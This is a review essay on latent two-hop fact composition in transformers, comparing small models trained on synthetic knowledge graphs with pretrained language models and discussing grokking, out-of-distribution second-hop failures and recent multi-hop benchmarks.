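# Whether findings on fact composition in small transformers trained on synthetic knowledge hold for pretrained language models

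## Two-hop questions and the two ways of studying them

A two-hop question needs two facts in sequence. For example, answering "What year was Barack's wife born?" requires knowing that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964. Michelle is the bridge entity, which links the two facts but isn't named in the question. Large language models often get both single facts right but the two-hop question wrong when they have to answer immediately. Researchers have studied this failure in large models, which learned their facts from trillions of words of ordinary text, and in small models trained from scratch on a few hundred thousand invented facts. The small models have given cleaner findings, but it is much less clear how far those findings hold for large models.

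The Barack example comes from Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, whose setup later small-model studies have reused. They write a single fact, or atomic fact, as a subject, a relation and an object. Two atomic facts that share an entity then yield a composed fact (Wang and colleagues call it an "inferred fact"):

(h, r₁, b) and (b, r₂, t) together imply (h, r₁, r₂, t)

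Here h is Barack, r₁ is "wife", b is Michelle, r₂ is "birth year" and t is 1964. The model receives h, r₁ and r₂ and has to produce t. The first hop goes from Barack to his wife, Michelle, and the second goes from Michelle to her birth year, 1964.

### Two lookups in one forward pass

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token position. Its layers update these lists in a fixed order, and each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and the final list at the last position determines the next token. Knowledge that isn't in the prompt is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and this store is called parametric memory.

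Each layer runs once per forward pass, so the order of the lookups matters. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) illustrates this with the question of who is married to the performer of "Imagine". Suppose layer 20 stores the fact that John Lennon performed the song, and layer 10 stores the fact that his spouse is Yoko Ono. The model then identifies Lennon only after passing the layer where it could have looked up Ono. If a model scattered its facts evenly over the layers, any two would be in the right order about half the time. Bad ordering alone would therefore leave accuracy near 50%, or higher if the model stores some facts in more than one place, so a model that scores close to zero must have some other problem as well.

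Balesni and colleagues offer a possible explanation, which they call speculation. Training on "Russ's spouse is Hay" teaches a model to produce Hay as an output, while training on "Hay was born in Showing" teaches it to start from Hay as an input. A two-hop question needs one internal representation of Hay to serve as both, but nothing in the two separate sentences forces the output representation to resemble the input one.

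Token position matters too. In small-model studies, the question is three tokens in the order h, r₁, r₂, so Michelle can first appear at the position of "wife", and 1964 has to be ready one token later. English often puts the second relation first. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) includes the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", in which "mother" is the second relation and the model cannot identify Stevie Wonder before the end of the song title.

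Latent composition means combining stored facts inside the forward pass, without writing the bridge entity. Some authors, including Venuto and Venuto (2026) in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, call it implicit reasoning. Two other ways of answering a two-hop question avoid most of the difficulty.

One is chain of thought, in which the model writes its intermediate steps before the answer. Once it has written "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon", the name, which is the bridge entity, is ordinary input text. The next forward pass can read it in at the first layer and use all the layers for the second lookup. Filler tokens, such as a row of dots or a stretch of counting between question and answer, are an in-between case because they give the model more positions to compute at but never state the bridge entity.

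The other way is to put the facts in the prompt. Yang and Gribovskaya's team note that a model can complete the "Superstition" sentence with "Lula" if the preceding text states that the singer is Stevie Wonder and that his mother is Lula. The model still has to join the two facts, but it does not have to retrieve either from its weights. Its success is therefore not evidence of latent composition of facts stored in those weights.

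The distinction matters in practice. Wang and colleagues argue that a model which cannot compose its facts has to store their consequences separately, so updating a fact will not update its consequences. They add that chain of thought is not available during pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text in which a model learns most of what it knows. Balesni and colleagues care how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down because people overseeing AI can read a written chain of thought but not a forward pass.

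### Training a small model on an invented world

Small-model studies start from a knowledge graph, a set of entities with labelled links between them. The standard version has 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity has 20 randomly chosen relations, each linking it to another random entity, which makes 40,000 atomic facts. These facts are meaningless, and no model can have been trained on them before.

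The experimenter then splits the facts into two groups. In the setup of Wang and colleagues, 95% are in-distribution (ID) facts, which also serve as parts of composed facts in training. The other 5% are out-of-distribution (OOD) facts, which the model sees in training only on their own. The training set contains all the atomic facts and a random sample of the composed facts that follow from pairs of ID facts. The composed-to-atomic ratio, written φ, is the size of that sample divided by the number of ID facts.

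*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds this setup with 38,000 ID facts, 2,000 OOD facts and, at φ = 7.2, 273,600 composed facts. On average, 19 of an entity's 20 outgoing facts are ID facts, so about 722,000 pairs of ID facts are possible, and the model trains on about 38% of them. The test questions join either two ID facts in a pairing left out of training or two OOD facts, and Zhang and colleagues add mixed cases in which only one hop is OOD.

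When the training data is synthetic, the experimenter knows how often each fact appeared, in what form, and whether the answer to a test question ever appeared beside its subject. If the model answers a composed question that was withheld from training, it did not memorize that answer. The experimenter can also vary φ or the number of layers while keeping everything else fixed, so if the result changes, that is good evidence of a cause. Zhang and colleagues say they work this way because pretraining data is opaque.

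The drawback is that the results strictly apply only to the invented world. Wang and colleagues concede "certain distances" between their settings and practice, but hold that solid understanding of an artificial case is worth more than doubtful claims about a realistic one. That is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't settle whether the findings transfer to pretrained models. A failure in a small model shows only that one training recipe did not produce composition, and transformers trained differently might still learn it. Balesni and colleagues warn that an artificial setup far from the way developers train leading models can cause "spurious failures" of this sort.

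### Questioning a pretrained model

The other approach is to test a pretrained model on real-world facts. Yang and colleagues built 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and tested three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2 on them. When a model's weights are public, as LLaMA-2's are, researchers can also check its middle layers for traces of the bridge entity.

This approach studies the models people use and natural facts, meaning real-world facts learned in pretraining. Its weakness is that a model can take a shortcut, reaching the right answer without using the bridge entity. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model should first recall the year, 1984, and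 then the host, the United States. But Johansson's name and "United States" appear together in many documents, so a model could answer correctly just by associating the two. It could also answer correctly by guessing the United States whenever a question asks for a country. By their count, 85% of the questions in one earlier dataset were open to shortcuts.

Excluding them requires searching the training text, which only the developer can do for most models. Yang and Kassner's team searched about 4.8 billion public documents as a stand-in and kept only questions whose subject and answer never appear in the same document. They then measured latent composability, which is the share of two-hop questions that a model answers without chain of thought, among those whose single facts it knows. Other papers report the share of failures instead, as the "compositionality gap". Above-chance success on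 the filtered questions is decent evidence that a model composes facts. It reveals little about why, because the researcher still doesn't know how often each fact appeared in training or how many related composed facts did.

In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released a family of models together with their training data, up to 5.9 trillion tokens for the main phase. Anyone can search that text for a pair of names, but varying how often a given fact occurs would still require training again, and pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model took about 47 days on as many as 1,024 processors. A right answer also doesn't have to come from a single process. Yang and Gribovskaya's team expect a large model to use several at once, from crude word association to real two-step lookup.

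Some studies fall between these two approaches. Balesni and colleagues fine-tune pretrained models (train them a little further) on synthetic facts, which the experimenter invents. This removes the shortcuts while keeping a realistic model. Yang and Kassner's team object that such experiments do not show how much latent composition arises naturally in pretraining, and that fine-tuning can have side effects. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, control the pretraining itself, in natural language, and strictly separate people who appear in composed contexts from those who never do.

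### How far apart the two settings are

The model of Wang and colleagues is typical of the small transformers in this comparison. It has 8 layers and a width of 768, meaning that it represents each position as a list of 768 numbers. The usual estimate for this design (12 × width² weights per layer) gives about 57 million weights. One pass over the 313,600 training facts takes about 610 steps at a batch size of 512. The model fits its training data after about 14,000 steps, but its answers to unseen ID questions become nearly perfect only after roughly 50 times as many steps, or more than 1,100 passes. Generalization that comes this long after a model has fitted its training data is called grokking.

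Figures for the size and training of pretrained models are scattered across papers on other subjects. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) lists eight open models with 7 to 14 billion weights and 28 to 42 layers. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) reports that the main pretraining phase of OLMo-2 7B, a predecessor of Olmo 3, was one pass over about 4 trillion tokens. According to *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026), the Pythia models, an older open family, were trained for just under one pass over their corpus, or about one and a half passes over the deduplicated version. Newer recipes repeat some material on purpose. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a schedule, modelled on Olmo 3's, that sorts web text into twenty quality tiers and sets a repeat rate for each.

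| | Small model, invented facts | Pretrained model, ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 8 | 28 to 42 |
| Width | 768 | 3,072 to 5,120 |
| Weights | about 57 million | 7 to 14 billion |
| Training data | about 1.2 million tokens | about 4 to 6 trillion tokens |
| Passes over the data | more than 1,000 | about one, more for favoured documents |
| Form of a fact | one fixed string of three tokens | many sentences in many wordings |
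| Entity names | one token each | usually several tokens |
| Composed-to-atomic ratio | chosen by the experimenter, here 7.2 | unknown |
| Record of what the model saw | complete | usually closed; at best public but huge |

Four of these differences could plausibly change the result: training length, fact frequency, rephrasing, and model size and depth. The small model composes facts only after a very long run over the same data, whereas no developer trains a model on a thousand passes over web data. However, a single pass over trillions of tokens may contain a famous fact many thousands of times and an obscure one only twice, so training length and fact frequency have to be considered separately. Fact frequency includes the share of composed facts, and little is known about that share in pretraining data. Balesni and colleagues say it is unclear whether ordinary pretraining data has a ratio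 like those that favour composition in small models. Rephrasing might help by pushing a model to store the fact instead of the sentence, or it might hinder by spreading the evidence over many wordings. More layers give a forward pass more room to finish the first lookup before it needs the second.

The single-token names seem to matter less. When Wang and colleagues gave each entity a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, the model still generalized on ID questions, but later.

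### What "transfer" could mean

The claim that a small-model finding transfers to pretrained models can mean three things, and they need different evidence.

In the strongest sense, the findings hold if the same numbers apply to pretrained models. If composition in the small model starts to improve sharply at some value of φ, or after some number of passes, a pretrained model should need about the same. This would be surprising given the table. Testing it also requires quantities that nobody has measured for a pretraining corpus, especially φ.

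A weaker reading is that whatever makes composition easier in the small model, such as a larger share of composed facts, should also make it easier in the large one, by any amount. Researchers can test this without matching the scales, by comparing facts or models that differ in the condition of interest. The main hazard is shortcuts, because a fact pair that occurs more often in training gives a model more chances both to learn composition and to memorize the answer, and either would raise the score.

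On the remaining reading, a finding holds if the pretrained model uses the same internal mechanism. In the small model, the lower layers find the bridge entity and the upper layers use it to look up the answer. A pretrained model might do the same or might reach the same answers another way. Researchers have to inspect or alter its internal states to find out, because scores alone can't distinguish the two. Venuto and Venuto expect the stages of composition to be more spread out and harder to identify in larger models. They also expect their general principle, that training data can connect a learned way of composing to facts outside it, to be relevant beyond their setting, though their particular data format may not carry over. The ordering of conditions could therefore transfer even if the numbers or the mechanism do not.

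## What small transformers trained on synthetic facts learn, and what that predicts

Wang and colleagues trained their small transformer to predict only the final entity of each atomic or composed fact. At φ = 7.2, its accuracy on unseen questions that join two ID facts was still no higher than 9.2% when its training accuracy passed 99%. Accuracy on those questions approached 100% only after the much longer grokking phase. Anyone who stopped training when training accuracy levelled off would have concluded that the model could not compose facts.

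On questions that join two OOD facts, however, the model's accuracy stayed at zero, even though it had learned each fact on its own. Training ran for 2 million steps, nearly three times as long as the ID questions had needed. So what the model had learned worked only for facts it had already seen in combination, and was not a general procedure for looking up one fact and then another.

### What sets the pace

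Wang and colleagues then varied φ while keeping the number of entities at 2,000. ID accuracy rose sooner at higher values of φ. At φ = 18, the model answered 96.7% of unseen ID questions correctly before it had finished fitting its training data, so generalization was hardly delayed. OOD accuracy was zero at every value of φ.

A higher φ also means a larger training set, and earlier researchers had explained grokking by a critical data size, below which a model only memorizes. To separate the effects of φ and data size, Wang and colleagues fixed φ at 9.0 and varied the number of entities, which changes the numbers of atomic and composed facts in the same proportion. The lag between fitting the training data and answering unseen questions barely changed. They suggest that the distribution of the data, rather than its size, determines whether and how fast a model generalizes. The conclusion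 about speed holds when training is measured in passes over the data, as it was in this comparison. A larger training set takes more steps per pass, so it still needs more computation.

In this graph, φ is also the average number of times an ID fact serves as a second hop in training, because every composed fact has exactly one second hop. Each entity has about 19 outgoing ID facts, so φ can't go much above 19, and at φ = 18 the model trains on about 95% of all ID pairs. Raising φ therefore increases the proportion of composed facts, the share of possible combinations the model has seen, and how often each ID fact serves as a second hop. The experiments can't separate the effects of these three changes, which need not occur together in ordinary text.

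### A storage argument for the delay

Wang and colleagues explain the delay by how much a model has to store. A model can fit the training data by memorizing every atomic fact and every composed fact separately. It can also compose facts, by storing the atomic facts in its lower layers for the first hop and a second copy in its upper layers for the second hop. It needs the second copy because the bridge entity becomes available only partway up the layers.

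If A is the number of atomic facts and I is the number of ID facts among them, the two solutions need:

- memorizing: A + φ × I items
- composing: at most 2 × A items

With A = 40,000, I = 38,000 and φ = 7.2, memorizing takes 40,000 + 273,600 = 313,600 items. Composing takes at most 80,000, or 78,000 after excluding the 2,000 OOD facts that never serve as second hops. Wang and colleagues state the bound in general terms, and the numbers here and in the table are calculated from their setup, not measured.

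| φ | Composed facts in training | Items if memorized | Items if composed, at most | Share of possible ID pairs in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 | 205,200 | 245,200 | 80,000 | 28% |
| 7.2 | 273,600 | 313,600 | 80,000 | 38% |
| 9.0 | 342,000 | 382,000 | 80,000 | 47% |
| 12.6 | 478,800 | 518,800 | 80,000 | 66% |
| 18.0 | 684,000 | 724,000 | 80,000 | 95% |

The model learns to memorize first, but weight decay steadily shrinks its weights during training and so favours a solution that needs less storage. Memorizing requires storing about four times as many items as composing at φ = 7.2, and about nine times as many at φ = 18, so the pressure to switch to composing grows with φ. At φ = 1, memorizing would take only 78,000 items and there would be little pressure to switch. The argument also accounts for the result on data size, because doubling the number of entities doubles both counts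 and leaves their ratio unchanged. It also implies that stronger weight decay should shorten the delay, which Wang and colleagues confirmed at φ = 9.0.

When the model finished memorizing, its middle layers already contained the bridge entity, but the entity had very little effect on the answer. Its influence grew over the long training that followed, as the upper layers learned to perform the second hop. This fits a slow switch from one solution to the other.

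Counting stored items gives the correct direction for each effect, but not a threshold for φ or a number of steps. The argument also starts from a model that has already memorized its composed facts and can save space by dropping them. A pretrained model that reads most sentences once or twice may never memorize most of the composed statements in its training text. It would then have less space to save, and the two solutions may not compete in the same way.

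The same account explains the failure on OOD facts. No training example rewards the model for storing an OOD fact in its upper layers, so it stores none there. Wang and colleagues found both the bridge entity and the second relation in the middle layers on OOD questions, as on ID questions. In the Michelle example, the model would identify Michelle but have no record of her birth year in the upper layers, where it needs one.

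As a control, Wang and colleagues trained a model to compare two entities on an attribute such as age, using single attribute values and a sample of comparisons. The model could look up both values in the lower layers at the same time, since neither lookup depends on the other, so it needed only one copy of each fact. This time it did learn to handle OOD facts, those it had only seen alone, again after a long delay. A standard transformer can therefore apply a learned rule to such facts, but it can't easily use them late in a sequence of lookups. If the cause is that the upper layers lack a copy of the fact, making the upper and lower layers share their weights should help. In a further test of this, OOD accuracy did rise, though much more slowly than ID accuracy.

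### Which hop fails

In the OOD test of Wang and colleagues, both facts in each question are OOD, so the scores alone don't show which lookup fails. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, used the same graph, split and φ, but separately tested questions that combine an ID fact with an OOD one. They trained for up to three weeks and saw three phases. The model first memorized its training data, then learned to answer unseen ID questions, and much later those with an OOD first hop and an ID second hop. It never learned to answer questions with an OOD second hop, whether the first hop was ID or OOD. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in their own runs.

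The order of the tokens helps explain the asymmetry. An atomic question reads "Barack, wife" and a composed question reads "Barack, wife, birth year". Because a transformer's internal state at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it, the state at "wife" is identical in both. Learning the atomic fact therefore trains the same state that the first hop depends on. Learning "Michelle, birth year" doesn't help the second hop in this way, because Michelle is an input token in that fact but an intermediate state in the composed question.

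Zhang and colleagues argue that atomic facts teach the upper layers only to turn an answer into an output, because the model has already worked out the answer by layer 5 of 8. A linear formula almost perfectly reproduced the remaining layers' computation for atomic questions, but it did much less well for composed ones, where those layers still have to combine the bridge entity with the second relation. They then trained only the upper layers further, on OOD facts supplied as internal states instead of tokens. Accuracy on OOD second hops improved substantially, even though they added no composed facts. This is better evidence than the linear fit because changing the suspected cause repaired the failure.

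Ye and colleagues also showed that a model's ability to use a fact as a second hop depends on the fact's role in training, not on how well the model knows it. They removed every composed training fact that used certain ID facts as second hops, but kept those ID facts on their own and as first hops. The model failed on unseen questions that needed them as second hops, while its accuracy on other questions did not drop. The model also learned to answer unseen questions earlier when their second-hop facts had appeared in that role more often in training. In another run, they trained on composed facts alone, without any atomic facts. The model still learned to answer unseen ID questions, though later, so learning facts on their own was not strictly necessary in this setting.

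Success with an OOD first hop appeared when 80% of the atomic facts were ID, but not when 50% or 30% were, and it disappeared when Ye and colleagues removed the ID facts from the atomic training data. They conclude that the model shifts its internal states for OOD facts towards those it has formed for ID facts, and they call the success "illusory". That seems too strong, since the model does answer correctly using a fact it has never seen in combination. But their results are good reason to expect this success only where most facts appear in combination with others.

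The pattern also holds for three-hop questions. Ye and colleagues trained a model on a smaller world of 1,000 entities and tested every combination of ID and OOD facts. Among questions with any OOD fact, the model improved substantially only on those where the OOD fact came first.

### Whether the long training is essential

*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) disputes that grokking creates a new way of reasoning. The researchers used the 40,000-fact world with a transformer that shares weights between layers and can therefore learn to answer OOD questions. On the standard data, this took about a million steps. They then added composed facts that paired each tested OOD fact with an ID fact, with the OOD fact as either the first or the second hop. With these additions, the model learned to answer the OOD questions within 300,000 steps, apparently by the same route, judging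 from its middle layers. They think the route forms early and the model spends the long later stage connecting the remaining facts to it one by one.

If He and colleagues are right, a model needs either long training or many composed examples, but not necessarily both. Wang and colleagues' φ = 18 result points to the same conclusion, but He and colleagues limit their claims to models with shared weights, so the agreement is suggestive at best.

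They also report what they call fake grokking. When they added composed facts that used the OOD facts only as second hops, accuracy rose late in training, as in ordinary grokking, but they couldn't read the correct bridge entity from the middle layers. That failure is weak evidence by itself, because Ye and colleagues could read the bridge entity in 92% of cases while their model was still memorizing and couldn't yet compose anything, and they found that the readable form may later disappear while composition improves. He and colleagues have stronger evidence from teaching new facts to the models that showed fake grokking. The models memorized these facts but did not learn to combine them with old ones.

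Even the models that had grokked in the intended way had trouble with new facts. He and colleagues fine-tuned them on 2,000 new atomic facts, mixed with some of the old material. The models could use a new fact as the first hop almost immediately. When the new fact was the second hop, they found the correct bridge entity but still failed, and overcoming this took either another long stretch of training or many more examples. The storage argument doesn't predict this failure, since a model with shared weights shouldn't need a separate copy of the fact in its upper layers. A missing copy is probably only part of the explanation.

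### Showing a fact in the second-hop position

Venuto and Venuto found a way around this failure that changes only the training data, so it may not be a limit of the ordinary transformer. An atomic fact normally has its subject in the first position of the input and its relation in the second. They added another version of each fact with a meaningless placeholder in front, which moves the subject to the second position and the relation to the third. In a composed question, the bridge entity emerges at the second position, and the second relation is at the third. The added examples contain no composed facts.

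With this addition, a standard 8-layer transformer eventually answered all its OOD questions correctly, whereas accuracy stayed near zero without it. The main experiment used a smaller and denser world than usual, with 200 entities, 20 relations, a fact for every entity and relation, and a φ of 12.6.

Venuto and Venuto then removed parts of the intervention to see which ones it needs:

- They kept the new format for OOD facts but dropped it for ID facts. The model no longer answered OOD questions, so seeing a fact in the second-hop position is not enough by itself.
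- They used the new format for all ID facts but only some OOD facts. The model then answered only part of the OOD questions.
- They kept the new format for all facts but removed the composed facts. The model failed on both ID and OOD questions.

They infer that the shared format links ID facts to OOD facts. ID facts appear both in composed facts and in the new format, and OOD facts also appear in the new format, so what the model learns about composing ID facts can extend to OOD facts. This is plausible but remains a hypothesis, because the experiments vary the training data and measure accuracy, which can't show whether the model now stores OOD facts in its upper layers or has found another solution.

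The result is also less complete at the original scale of 2,000 entities and 200 relations, where OOD accuracy rose but did not reach 100% within the same number of steps. That world has ten times as many atomic facts as the small one, so the same number of steps makes far fewer passes over the data. Venuto and Venuto expect that longer training would close the gap but were unable to test it. Giving the new format to only some OOD facts worked partly in the small world but not at all in the large one.

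Even so, the experiment changes what one should expect from pretrained models, because it shows that a standard transformer can use a fact as a second hop without having seen it in a composed fact, provided the training data presents it in a suitable form. The usual small-model setup puts every atomic fact in the same two positions. Ordinary text puts the same fact at the start of a sentence, in a relative clause or in the middle of a paragraph, so it may supply some of the variety that the small-model setup lacks. The first of the three ablations suggests that the text also needs to link the fact to facts that the model has learned to compose, and ordinary text may not do this.

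### What the model has to predict

Pretrained models also differ from most of these small models in their training target. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, point out that controlled studies such as those of Wang and Ye train the model to predict only the answer, whereas a language model is trained to predict every token. The difference matters most just before the second hop. After "the mother of Anna's", the next word could be any of several relations, and some of the model's training goes toward predicting which one the text contains.

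Zhang and Chen built a small artificial language to compare both kinds of training. It had two separate sets of 500 entities, and they included composed sentences for only one set. A standard 8-layer transformer never answered more than 1.2% of the questions about the other set correctly, whichever way they trained it. This agrees with the earlier failures, but it is not a clean replication, because the set with composed sentences had only two for each atomic fact, well below the φ of Wang and colleagues, and the model also did poorly on unseen questions about that set.

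To study the training target, Zhang and Chen designed models that run the same layers twice and pass the bridge entity to the second run as an ordinary input token. When one of these models was trained to predict only the answer, its accuracy on the unfamiliar set reached 99% and stayed there. When it was trained to predict every token, accuracy peaked at 78% on average and had fallen to 49% by the end of training. The model could still recall both atomic facts and find the bridge entity, but its accuracy fell on the second hop. The architectures are unusual and the language is tiny, and Zhang and Chen don't know why the decline happens. But the result is a reason not to assume that longer training can only help a language model compose facts.

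### Five predictions for pretrained models

The small-model researchers say little about pretrained models. Wang and colleagues think that their mixture of atomic and composed facts captures part of what happens in pretraining. Ye and colleagues assume that real text, like their training set, contains more chains of connected facts than isolated facts. Neither team measured this in a corpus, and Ye and colleagues describe their findings as only "preliminary guidance" for large models. The predictions below therefore cover directions and patterns, not particular values of φ or numbers of steps.

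1. Composition keeps improving long after the model has learned the single facts. If researchers test successive saved versions of one pretrained model, its accuracy on two-hop questions should go on rising after its accuracy on the single facts has levelled off. This is an inference from the small models, and Wang and colleagues do not claim it for pretrained ones. There are already two reasons to doubt it. The delay can vanish when composed facts are plentiful, and the experiments of Zhang and Chen suggest that training on every token can undo some of the gain.

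2. φ, not the volume of data, sets the pace. Facts that the training text often combines with other facts should compose better than equally common facts that it mostly states alone. Adding more text with the same mixture should make little difference. Wang and colleagues argue that data distribution matters more than data size for grokking in general, but the application to pretraining is again an inference. Since nobody has measured φ for a pretraining corpus, any test has to rely on a substitute. A positive result would also leave open whether the proportion of composed facts matters, or the number of times each fact has served as a second hop.

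3. A fact that never served as a second hop in training cannot serve as one afterwards. This is the most demanding prediction, because it concerns complete failure and not just slower learning. It is also the one that comes closest to the authors' own claims. Wang and colleagues suggest that missing upper-layer copies could explain why there is better evidence for the first hop than for the second in large language models. Ye and colleagues offer the need for second-hop training as a possible reason why large models struggle to use separately learned facts in multi-hop questions. Reliable success with such facts would refute the prediction as it stands. After the work of Venuto and Venuto, though, a weaker version is easier to defend: the fact cannot serve as a second hop unless training also presents it in a form that it shares with facts the model has learned to compose.

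4. Larger models learn faster but show the same pattern. Wang and colleagues trained larger versions of their model at three values of φ, and these needed fewer steps but did not learn anything different. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with roughly 26 times as many weights as the usual small one. It went through the same three phases, although its accuracy on OOD first hops fluctuated a great deal. Extending this to pretrained models that are larger still is an inference. Higher two-hop scores in larger models would not refute it, because a model that learns faster will be further along after the same amount of training. Success on second hops that smaller models can't learn at all would be much harder to reconcile with it.

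5. The model resolves the first hop in its lower layers and the second in its upper layers. In the 8-layer models the handover comes at about layer 5, and three teams found it there independently. Wang and colleagues use this division of labour to explain why large models have trouble with the second hop, so they go some way towards drawing the prediction themselves. Its extension to a whole range of pretrained models, with different depths and wordings, is an inference. Finding the bridge entity in the middle layers would not be enough to confirm it, given that the small models contain a readable bridge entity before they can use it. Researchers would have to change that internal state and see the answer change with it.

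## How well pretrained models combine facts they know

Recent pretrained models can combine facts without writing out the bridge entity, but they still fail often. The most careful recent figures come from a test of two-, three- and four-hop questions that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, published in January 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 46% of his two-hop questions correctly when it had to reply immediately, and 60% when he put filler tokens between the question and the answer. A smaller, informal test from September 2026 suggests that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can manage some chains of four or five lookups.

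Papers on small models tend to be more pessimistic about how well pretrained models combine facts. Zhang and Chen write that pretrained models struggle with latent two-hop questions, and Zhang and colleagues describe the failures as unstable across domains and settings. Most of the studies these papers cite as evidence are from 2023 and 2024, so they tested much older models. Those studies are still useful because they showed how easily researchers can mistake something else for composition when they test a model.

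### Right answers without composition

A model can answer a two-hop question correctly in at least three ways that don't involve the bridge entity. One is to memorize the composed fact. If a news article says that Barack's wife was born in 1964, the model can store that as a single fact without ever connecting it with Michelle.

The model may also link the subject directly to the answer, as in the Johansson question. It can do this if the two names often occur close together, even if no text states the composed fact. Or it may guess from frequency, which it can do without having seen the subject.

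All three inflate the score, but tests can also understate how well a model combines facts. A model that has never learned Michelle's birth year will fail the question even if it is good at combining facts. Researchers therefore test the single facts too, and either count only the questions whose facts the model has learned or choose facts that nearly any large model will have learned.

### SOCRATES and the split between countries and years

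Yang and colleagues built a dataset called SOCRATES, short for "shortcut-free latent reasoning", to block these routes. They chose its relations and facts to avoid shortcuts, and used the document search described earlier to exclude questions whose subject and answer appear together. They also removed questions that a model might answer by guessing or by exploiting a partial match in the wording. For example, a model could infer "Japan" from the name "University of Tokyo" without recalling where the university is.

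The document search deals with memorized answers and direct links, because both depend on text that contains the subject and the answer. It doesn't prevent guessing, so the dataset also needs the other filters. Some shortcuts may survive the search, because a model may have trained on a page that the public collection lacks. The rule also discards questions that a model could have answered by composing facts, because the subject and answer once appeared on the same page. The remaining questions join subjects and answers that people rarely mention together.

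In the best models that Yang and colleagues tested, latent composability was about 80% when the bridge entity was a country and about 5% when it was a year. Latent composability counts only questions whose single facts the model knows, so missing knowledge can't explain the difference. The bridge in the Johansson question is a year, 1984, so a model of that period that answered it correctly probably used a shortcut instead of the year.

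The small-model experiments suggest one possible reason for the split between countries and years. Ordinary text often starts from a country and goes on to its capital, currency or language, so pretraining text may use facts about countries as second hops more often than facts about years. But the split could also arise because there are only about 200 countries, because a model may represent years differently from names, or because the questions about countries and years use different relations.

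Yang and colleagues also found the bridge entity in the models' internal states more often for the kinds of question with higher latent composability, and saw the ability emerge during pretraining. The models did considerably better when they could write out their steps. These scores come from models of the GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet generation, so they are no guide to current models. They still show that an average two-hop score depends heavily on the mix of questions, since the same model can do well on one kind and fail almost completely on another.

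### Questions chained through numbers

Greenblatt avoided shortcuts by joining facts that people have little reason to write about together. Each chain in his dataset begins with a whole number, n. Usually the model must recall this number, such as an element's atomic number, a person's age at death or a US state's number of seats in the House of Representatives. The number then identifies something else, such as the element with atomic number n, the nth US state to join the union or the winner of an award in the year 1900 + n.

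One of his two-hop questions is "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon. In a three-hop question, the model has to name the flower of the Nth state to join the US, where N is Pushkin's age at death. Pushkin died at 37, the 37th state was Nebraska, and its flower is goldenrod. Because a number can connect almost any two topics, the subject and the answer are seldom related.

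Greenblatt took several further precautions:

- He chose question types with many possible answers, so that always giving the most common one would score below 5%. He applied the same rule to the intermediate values.
- He avoided phrases that a model might treat as a name. "17th US president" so often introduces Andrew Johnson that a question about this president's birthday is closer to one hop than two.
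- He never used the same type of lookup twice in a chain. Otherwise a question could undo itself, for example by asking which element has the atomic number of oxygen.
- He checked that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 knew the facts. It answered 99.7% of the single lookups correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could write out its reasoning.

These precautions make it unlikely that high scores come from guessing or that low scores come from missing knowledge, at least for Opus 4.5. An older model may know fewer of the facts, which could explain part of its failure. Greenblatt also relied on the pairings being odd instead of searching for them in training text, and some are less odd than others. A reference page on West Virginia may state both its motto and that it was the 35th state, so a model could connect the number 35 with the motto directly. Greenblatt acknowledges that the dataset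 has a limited range of question types.

### What the models scored

The filler tokens in this test were the numbers from 1 to 300. The last column of the table is calculated from the two-hop scores.

| Model and setting | Two hops | Three hops | Two-hop score squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, filler | 60% | 34% | 36% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no filler | 46% | 18% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4, filler | 31% | 7% | 10% |
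| Claude Opus 4, no filler | 17% | 5% | 3% |
| GPT-4, best setting | 9.7% | 3.9% | 1% |

Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions. GPT-4's three-hop score was also within the range expected from guessing, so there is no evidence here that it can chain three facts. Its two-hop score was somewhat above that range, but far below Gemini 3 Pro's.

The squared scores are the three-hop scores we would expect if every lookup after the first succeeded with the same probability, independently of the others. For Gemini 3 Pro, they are close to the actual three-hop results. The same calculation gives about 22% for four hops with filler, but Gemini scored far lower. The comparison is rough because the four-hop questions use a different mix of lookups. Still, it suggests that long chains run into a limit rather than just accumulating errors at a steady rate.

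Gemini's score is more impressive given the 5% result for years in SOCRATES, because most of the dataset's chains pass through a number or a year. But the two results can't be combined into one trend, because the datasets use different relations and filters, and SOCRATES leaves out questions whose individual facts a model doesn't know.

Filler roughly doubled Opus 4's two-hop score and Gemini's three-hop score. Repeating the question several times had a similar effect. The extra positions don't add sequential layers before the answer, because every position passes through the same number of layers. The small transformers answer without filler, so the pretrained models' scores without filler are the fairer comparison.

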